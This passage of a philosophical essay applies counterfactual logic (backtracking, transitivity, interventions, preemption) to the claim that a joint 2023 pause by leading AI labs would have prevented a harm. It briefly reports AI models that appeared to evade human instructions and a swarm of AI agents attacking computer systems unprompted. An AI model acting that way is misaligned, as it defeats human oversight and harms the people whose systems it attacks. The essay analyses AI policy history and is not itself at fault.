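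The historian Richard Evans, a leading critic of counterfactual history, defends Fogel by denying that his work was counterfactual. In Evans's view, Fogel removed the railways from a statistical model to measure what they contributed, and never suggested that Americans might not have built them. Virmajoki replies that measuring a contribution already involves a counterfactual claim. According to Virmajoki, Evans assumes that a true counterfactual historian removes an event from the past, as if with a "metaphysical vacuum cleaner", and waits to see what takes its place.

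Fogel's and Elster's questions are both reasonable, and both apply to AI. Following Fogel, we could remove six months of frontier training from 2023 and estimate how far behind the labs would have been in 2026. Elster would ask whether the demand that drove the leading labs would have led other companies to train similar systems. His question is close to Hendrycks's argument that competitors would have gone ahead. But Hendrycks does not have to show that a pause was unlikely, because an intervention stops only the labs named in the antecedent and leaves others free to take advantage of the pause.

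We also have to decide what to compare the labs' actual conduct with. Jeong (2025), in *When to Use Counterfactuals in Causal Historiography*, advises historians to state the alternative explicitly, especially when they might choose one merely because the actual event prevented it. If the labs had not carried on at full speed in April 2023, perhaps they would have released their next models a few months later. Compared with that delay, carrying on may have made no difference to H, but a complete stop might still have made one.

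Zhao offers a reason to keep the minimal rewrite rule, even for people who like interventions. We can learn from changing one thing only if we can hold other things fixed, and sceptics say that history is too interconnected for that. Lebow thinks "surgical" counterfactuals are no more realistic than surgical air strikes. Zhao suggests that the rule helps us avoid the cases where this problem is worst. If an outcome could have been different only after a great deal of earlier history had changed, it is probably tied to many other things. The enormous size of sauropod dinosaurs, for example, resulted from their body shape, how they laid eggs and pressure from predators. We can't sensibly imagine small sauropods with all of that unchanged.

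This is a fair warning about a joint pause. One executive might easily have decided differently in late March 2023. A simultaneous stop by three rivals would have depended on their investors, their contracts and their fear of one another, so we should be less confident about what would have followed it. But low confidence doesn't justify replacing the question with one about a regulator or an accident. Virmajoki agrees that working out the consequences is the difficult part, and complains that philosophers have neglected it because they were arguing about antecedents.

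### Whether a pause was available in 2023

If we apply Reiss's test, we need to know what the people who ran the labs wanted in early 2023 and what stood in their way. Tegmark's remark about a race to the bottom suggests that some executives might have stopped if the others had, and an agreement between the labs could have removed that obstacle. Amodei objected that the models were too weak to learn much from, and an executive who shared his view would have had no reason to sign even a perfect agreement.

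*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, describes the first obstacle. It says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. It adds that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to set the pace for everyone, and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop them. In a personal comment on the page, Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that no individual actor is willing to stop alone. If the tools did not exist in July 2026, after three more years of work on AI policy, they almost certainly did not exist in April 2023. The competitive pressure in 2023 is harder to infer from the statement, because much more money was at stake by 2026.

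Two months later, on 12 September 2026, Amodei publicly called for companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably (Karpf 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng 2026) describes this as a rare moment of agreement between competitors. One might conclude that they could have agreed in 2023 too, if somebody had asked them in the right way.

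However, neither of the two reasons Amodei gave for changing his mind existed in 2023. The first was that AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since roughly the summer of 2026, and the second was that a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unprompted. We would have to move these events back three years to give the lab heads of 2023 the same reasons, much as we would have to move the elections to give Kennedy a reason to look tough. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. So even the 2026 agreement was much more limited than the pause in the running claim.

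Some evidence, though, suggests that the labs could have paused. Anthropic's delay in November 2026 shows that a leading lab can hold back a training run without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Amodei claims that the company had often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and says that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He has an interest in saying so, and Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for it to slow down. But a lab with a lead risks less by waiting, and OpenAI was in a similar position in March 2023, when it had just released GPT-4.

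We should also be careful with the word "never", because outcomes tend to look inevitable once we know them. Lebow describes an experiment with Tetlock in which foreign-policy experts judged how inevitable the Cuban missile crisis had been. Experts who first read about three points at which events might have gone differently thought it less inevitable, and those who also read arguments for each point thought it less inevitable still. This does not show which experts were right, since people also overrate the likelihood of any vividly described story. But someone who has never tried to imagine what might have led the labs to pause is probably too sure that they could not have.

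On this evidence, a joint pause by the three leading labs from April 2023 probably was not historically consistent, even if that requires only that the pause had a real chance of happening. A pause by one of them comes closer to meeting this standard, since a single chief executive might have been able to start it.

### "They would never have paused"

Even if the critic is right that the labs had almost no chance of pausing, it can still be true that H would not have happened had they paused. Similarly, Goodman's butter would have melted had it been heated to 150°F, even if it spent its whole existence in a locked freezer. On Lewis's theory, whether the claim about the labs is true depends on what happens in the closest worlds where they pause, however far away those worlds are.

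The objection also does not support the opposite conclusion, that a pause would not have helped, although people who say the labs would never have paused often draw it. If the antecedent fails Reiss's second condition, we may not use it to assert either that H would have happened anyway or that it would not have. A critic who wants to argue that a pause would have been useless has to consider what would have happened after one, as Lebow did with Kennedy's resolve.

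The objection does limit what we can do with the claim. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pause would have cut the probability of H from 0.9 to 0.4, and that the open letter raised the probability of a pause from one in a thousand to three in a thousand. The letter then reduced the probability of H by only 0.002 × 0.5, or one in a thousand, even though a pause would have made a large difference. A historian looking for realistic chances to prevent H that people missed will learn little from the effect a pause would have had, and should look elsewhere, perhaps at choices the labs made in 2025.

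The evidence that the labs would not have paused can still count indirectly against the claim. If we keep the past as it was, the labs face the same competition in October, which might lead them to drop any safety tests they had written during the pause. The critic would have to show that competition was strong enough to undo the effects of a six-month pause, which is a stronger claim than that it would have prevented one.

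## Which reading answers which question

A campaigner can grant that the labs would not have paused in the conditions of early 2023, and turn this into an argument for the pause:

1. Had the labs paused, there would have to have been shared alarm about AI beforehand.
2. Had there been shared alarm, H would not have happened.
3. So had the labs paused, H would not have happened.

"Shared alarm" means alarm among both the labs and legislators. Each premise is plausible by itself, but the two rely on different readings. The words "would have to have been" in one premise invite listeners to reason backwards from the pause to its causes. That premise is false on the standard reading, since the labs pause in a history without any alarm. Listeners judge the other premise by reasoning forwards from the alarm to its effects. Fisher (2016) reports in *Counterlegal dependence and causation's arrows*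 that P. B. Downing devised the story of Jim and Jack to show that combining the two kinds of reasoning in one context leads to inconsistency.

Keeping to one reading throughout would not rescue the argument, because counterfactuals do not chain together in this way.

### Why the chain breaks

*A Theory of Conditionals* (Stalnaker 1968) gives the standard counterexample to chaining counterfactuals, using J. Edgar Hoover, the anti-communist director of the FBI. If Hoover had been born a Russian, he would have been a communist. If he had been a communist, he would have been a traitor. It does not follow that if he had been born a Russian, he would have been a traitor.

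The Open Logic Project's *Transitivity* explains why the inference fails. In the closest world where Hoover is a communist, he was born in the United States and later turned against it. In the closest world where he was born in Russia, he is a loyal Soviet citizen. The premise about treason is true because of what happens in the first world, so we can't use it to draw conclusions about the second. Lewis's theory gives the same result if a Russian birth is a larger departure from the facts than a change of politics.

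Stalnaker also points out that if chaining were valid, we could add anything to an antecedent. Suppose this match would light if someone struck it. If someone soaked it overnight and then struck it, someone would have struck it. Chaining would let us conclude that the match would light if someone soaked it overnight and then struck it.

The campaigner's argument can fail in the same way. Suppose a mild alarm would have departed less from actual history than one strong enough to stop the labs. After a mild alarm, the labs keep training, and worried legislators pass safety rules that prevent H. After a strong alarm, the labs pause, legislators decide that the companies are handling the problem, and H happens once the labs resume.

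| World | Alarm | Do the labs pause? | Safety rules | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | None | No | None | Happens |
| Closest with an alarm | Mild | No | Passed | Does not happen |
| Closest with a pause | Strong | Yes | None | Happens |

Both of the campaigner's premises are true here. The closest world with a pause contains an alarm, and H does not happen in the closest world with an alarm. But the conclusion is false, because H happens in the closest world with a pause. The ranking of worlds is the same throughout, so a change of reading cannot explain why the argument fails.

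### A valid version

To make the argument valid, the campaigner has to suppose the pause and the alarm together:

1. Had the labs paused, there would have been shared alarm beforehand.
2. Had the labs paused and had there been shared alarm, H would not have happened.
3. So had the labs paused, H would not have happened.

The proof uses one of Stalnaker's conditions on which world is selected for an antecedent. If each of two antecedents is true in the world selected for the other, the same world is selected for both. By the first premise, there is also alarm in the world selected for "the labs paused", so "the labs paused and there was alarm" is true there. The labs also pause in the world selected for that longer antecedent, so the two worlds are the same, and by the second premise H does not happen there. Vandenburgh's *Causal Models and the Logic of Counterfactuals* lists a matching principle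 for Lewis's logic, which uses sets of closest worlds instead of single ones, so the proof also works in that logic.

In the table above, the new second premise is false because H happens in the only world with both a pause and an alarm. The campaigner must therefore show that an alarm strong enough to stop the labs would also have led to whatever prevents H. Showing that alarms generally make people more careful isn't enough.

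Both premises must also use the same reading. Since the first is true only if we backtrack, the conclusion is a backtracking claim too, and it doesn't establish that the failure to pause caused H. Fisher gives an example of a true backtracking claim in which, if a certain infant were eight months older, her parents would have conceived her earlier. Nobody thinks her present age caused the date of her conception. Likewise, both premises of the valid argument are true in pause model 1, yet the pause has no effect on H.

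Lewis guarded against this mistake in his analysis of causation. He held that a cause is linked to its effect by a chain in which each event depends counterfactually on the one before, and he allowed only the standard reading at every link. Such a chain can exist even when the effect would have happened without the cause, so Lewis did not need counterfactuals to be transitive. If he had allowed backtracking, the campaigner's original premises would have formed a chain in which the absence of alarm depended on the failure to pause, and H depended on the absence of alarm. The failure to pause in April 2023 would then count as a cause of H through the absence of alarm, even though that absence came before the failure to pause.

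### The sceptic's mirror argument

A sceptic can argue in the same way for the opposite verdict:

1. Had the labs paused, there would have to have been a disaster first.
2. Had there been a disaster, there would have been serious harm.
3. So a pause would have averted nothing.

We can repair the chain as before, by changing the second premise to "had the labs paused and had there been a disaster, there would have been serious harm". This premise is true because a disaster is a serious harm. On the backtracking reading, it follows that had the labs paused, there would still have been serious harm. It does not follow that the pause would have averted nothing, because H is a separate event, as in pause model 2, and the pause might still have prevented it.

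The premise about a disaster is also harder to support than it looks. The sceptic may say that the labs would have paused only after a disaster, meaning that without one they would not have paused. This is trivially true, because there was no disaster before April 2023, the labs did not pause, and on both Lewis's and Stalnaker's theories a conditional is true whenever both of its parts are. The argument instead requires the claim that if the labs had paused, there would have been a disaster.

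Stalnaker shows that such a conditional does not entail its contrapositive. Someone in the 1960s might have believed that if the United States halted its bombing, North Vietnam would not agree to negotiate, because it was determined to force a complete withdrawal of American troops. The same person would have denied that if North Vietnam agreed to negotiate, the United States would not have halted the bombing, because they thought North Vietnam would require a halt and much more before negotiating. Similarly, the labs' failure to pause in a year without a disaster does not show that a disaster was the likeliest thing to stop them. The campaigner's premise about alarm needs separate support for the same reason.

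Anthropic's six-week delay in 2026 gives a little evidence about what can lead a lab to stop. No incident prompted it, but *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that pressure on the industry had grown in the preceding months after AI models appeared to evade human instructions, and Amodei had already been worried enough in September to call for a slowdown. This fits the campaigner's premise about alarm better than the sceptic's premise about a disaster. One company's short delay is weak evidence about what would have stopped three companies in 2023, when there was less to be alarmed about. But on Lewis's theory, the sceptic's premise is false if even one of the closest worlds with a pause has no disaster.

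### Did the failure to pause cause the harm?

This question calls for the non-backtracking reading. Gallow imagines two people on a building with no safety net below. One says that the other would die if he jumped. The other replies that he has no death wish, so if he jumped there would be a net and he would live. The reply may be a reasonable remark about his character, but it gives him no reason to jump, because jumping will not put a net there.

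A chief executive deciding whether to pause in late March 2023 was in much the same position. Pausing would not have created an alarm in the previous year or the rules that might have followed from it. To find out whether the decision to carry on caused H, we therefore change only that decision and do not add the alarm. The change need not be one that anyone could have made deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that an intervention is a suitably external causal process and need not involve human action.

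If H would not have happened had the labs paused, the failure to pause was a cause of it. If H would have happened anyway, the failure to pause may still have been a cause. Suppose that one lab's model caused H, and that a rival's model would have caused a near-copy of it if the first lab had paused. The first lab's pause would not have spared anyone the harm, yet its decision to carry on still seems to be a cause of what actually happened. Philosophers call this preemption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, Lewis proposed a radical revision of his theory in 2000 because of doubts about how it dealt with preemption.

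### Would a pause policy have helped?

Someone who asks whether a policy would have helped may want to know how it would have worked under the circumstances that would really have led people to adopt it. To answer that, we need to backtrack to those circumstances and then intervene.

Suppose a town would have built a flood wall only after a bad flood. If we imagine adding the wall and changing nothing else, it protects a hundred riverside families from the next flood. But the earlier flood would also have persuaded half of them to move uphill, so a wall built after it would protect only fifty. To measure the wall's effect, we compare two histories that both include the earlier flood, one with the wall and one without. The first flood and the fifty families' move happen in both histories, so we should not attribute either to the wall.

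For a pause, we likewise work out what would have led to the policy, then compare the history in which the labs pause with one that has the same background but no pause. In Peña's formula, this difference is the effect of pausing under the changed circumstances. If the policy would have come as a package, such as a pause together with permanent inspections, we compare having the whole package with having none of it. Reiss's point about policymakers applies here, because they would not need to know which part of the package produced the effect. But it doesn't extend to the accident or alarm that led to the package, since nobody would have chosen that as part of the policy.

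Forecasts usually leave out the backtracking step. Gould and Bostock's estimate for a 60-day waiting period is one of the clearer claims about slowing AI because it specifies the restriction, the outcome and the model of AI progress that connects them. But they impose the wait on the model without asking why companies would accept it. If companies accepted it only after an incident that had already slowed their research, the wait itself might cause a longer or shorter delay than they estimate.

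### What would a pause have been evidence of?

In March 2023 an outsider could have said, "If the labs pause, something has frightened them." We now know that they did not pause, so "If the labs paused, something frightened them" sounds odd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the same oddness in "Bob never danced. If Bob danced, Leland danced", which goes away when the second sentence becomes "If Bob had danced, Leland would have danced." Today we would express the outsider's thought as "If the labs had paused, something would have to have frightened them." This is a backtracking claim, the right kind for answering what a pause would have revealed about its causes.

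People tried to draw such inferences from Anthropic's delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that the delay merely fit the company's training schedule. Another, RogerDearnaley, pointed out that Anthropic was making several other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to alignment and safety. The larger those sacrifices are, the less likely the delay was merely convenient scheduling.

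The apparent reasons for a pause can also affect what happens next. Lifland wants a pause partly to "signal seriousness to China". Whether a pause would send that signal is a question about its effects, so we should not change the past to answer it. But Chinese officials inside the imagined history would reason backwards from the pause to its likely causes. If the labs paused because of a small miracle, the officials might wrongly conclude that American researchers had discovered something terrible, and act on that belief.

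### Two kinds of counterfactual or one?

Woodward's view supports this way of matching readings to questions. He holds that backtracking and non-backtracking counterfactuals have different truth conditions and different uses. In the 2021 passage that von Kügelgen and colleagues quote, he recommends backtracking counterfactuals for asking how the past would have to have differed and for diagnostic reasoning, and non-backtracking ones for asking what causes what.

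This is good advice about use, but it doesn't show that there are two kinds of conditional. Khoo (2018) argues in *Backtracking Counterfactuals Revisited* that all counterfactuals concern the ways history could have gone from some past time, which the context determines. If that time is late March 2023, the labs pause without an alarm the year before, but if it is early 2022, an alarm is possible. On this view, the two readings differ in the date, and "if" means the same in both.

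Vandenburgh also proposes a single rule. We keep all the equations of a causal model and accept a counterfactual if its consequent holds after every minimal change to the background conditions that would bring about the antecedent. Suppose a member of a firing squad shoots only when the captain signals. Then if he had shot, the captain would have signalled. This counterfactual is no longer true if we add a background condition that lets him shoot on impulse, because he could then have shot without a signal.

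We can make the same addition to pause model 1, so that either an alarm or a private decision leads the labs to pause. H happens after a private decision but not after an alarm. On Vandenburgh's rule, "H would have happened had the labs paused" and "H would not have happened had the labs paused" are then both false. This is a reasonable response to a vague sentence. But someone who asked whether the failure to pause caused H wanted to consider only the private decision, and in the model, the answer to that question is definitely no. Woodward's division makes it easier to give that answer.

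The policy question is harder for Woodward's view because we have to backtrack to the adoption of the policy, then remove the policy while holding its background fixed. His view allows this if we keep track of which step we are on, though a single theory covering both steps would be more convenient.

On Fisher's account, we backtrack whenever the causal laws permit the antecedent. If they rule it out, we give up as few laws as possible and then change as little else as we can. Fisher tests this on Bennett's version of the quarrel, in which two laws hold: D'Arcy never asks Elizabeth for a favour after a quarrel, and she grants a favour only if he asks and they have not quarrelled. These laws permit him to ask, so if he had asked, there would have been no quarrel and she would have granted the favour. But they rule out his asking after a quarrel. Hiddleston's theory therefore counts it as true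 both that she would have granted the favour in that case and that she would have refused. Fisher drops only the law that D'Arcy never asks after a quarrel, so Elizabeth still refuses.

In pause model 1, this theory gives an answer where plain backtracking gave none. If the labs had paused, there would have been an alarm, and H would not have happened. To suppose that they had paused without an alarm, we give up only the law that they never do so, and we conclude that H would have happened. The theory gives both answers, and the wording of the antecedent shows which one we want.

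Fisher also argues against relying on interventions alone. A torch lights up only if it is switched on and has batteries in it. Suppose it had been switched on and had lit up. It would not have lit up if someone had removed the batteries. But if we use an intervention to set the light to "on", we cut its link to the batteries, and it stays on without them. A pause set by intervention would likewise survive any threat from investors, so we learn nothing from it about how firm the labs' resolve would have been. *Causal counterfactuals are not interventionist counterfactuals* (Fisher 2017) develops this objection further.

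The combined account has its own weakness, because people sometimes want to suppose that a law was broken even when a lawful history is available. In one of Fisher's examples, physicists detect a photon, and one says that if it had arrived a moment earlier, their careers would have been made. Fisher agrees that a colleague who objects that the photon would then have left earlier has missed the point, but leaves it to others to explain when listeners should take a remark to suppose a broken law. For "had the labs paused", the account backtracks by default, which is wrong for anyone asking about causes. As a practical fix, Fisher suggests inserting the word "miraculously".

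A further difficulty is that D'Arcy's pride is absolute by stipulation, whereas no strict law prevents companies from pausing without an alarm. The backtracking conclusion therefore doesn't follow with certainty, and we have to judge whether a pause with an alarm was more likely than one without.

### The running claim in three explicit forms

All three forms below concern the pause already specified. From 1 April to 30 September 2023, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do no training runs larger than GPT-4's and no smaller experiments on capabilities, while chip makers face no new restrictions. The harm is H or a near-copy of it by the end of 2026.

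The causal claim keeps the past as it was until the talks that a joint pause would have needed:

> The harm would not have happened if the three companies had stopped because their chief executives agreed to do so in talks that began in March 2023. This assumes that competition, regulation and AI's safety record were as they actually were until then, that there were no conditions on resuming, and that the talks affected H only through the stoppage.

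To judge this, we need to know what the companies would have learned in six months and what they would have done in October.

The policy claim includes a realistic reason for the policy, but puts that reason in both of the histories it compares:

> If a near miss at an AI lab in 2022 had led Congress to require the stoppage, followed by government tests of all larger models, the harm would have been less likely than if Congress had required neither after the same near miss. This comparison assumes that everything else was the same until Congress acted.

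Here we need evidence about how well the tests would have worked and whether Congress would have kept them in force.

The evidential claim allows the past to change from 2022, and keeps the usual ways in which companies and legislators respond to events:

If the three companies had stopped, with no conditions on resuming, the reason would most likely have been an alarm in 2022 that also led to lasting safety rules, and the harm would most likely not have happened. This assumes that history before 2022 was unchanged and that companies and legislators responded to events in their usual ways.

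Someone could refute this by showing that the pause would more likely have come from a private agreement than from an alarm, or that an alarm strong enough to stop the labs would not have led to lasting rules.

If the world works like pause model 1, the causal claim is false and the evidential claim is true. The policy claim is also true if the government tests are the rules that prevent H. To learn whether Congress needed to include the stoppage, one would have to compare its law with one that required only the tests.
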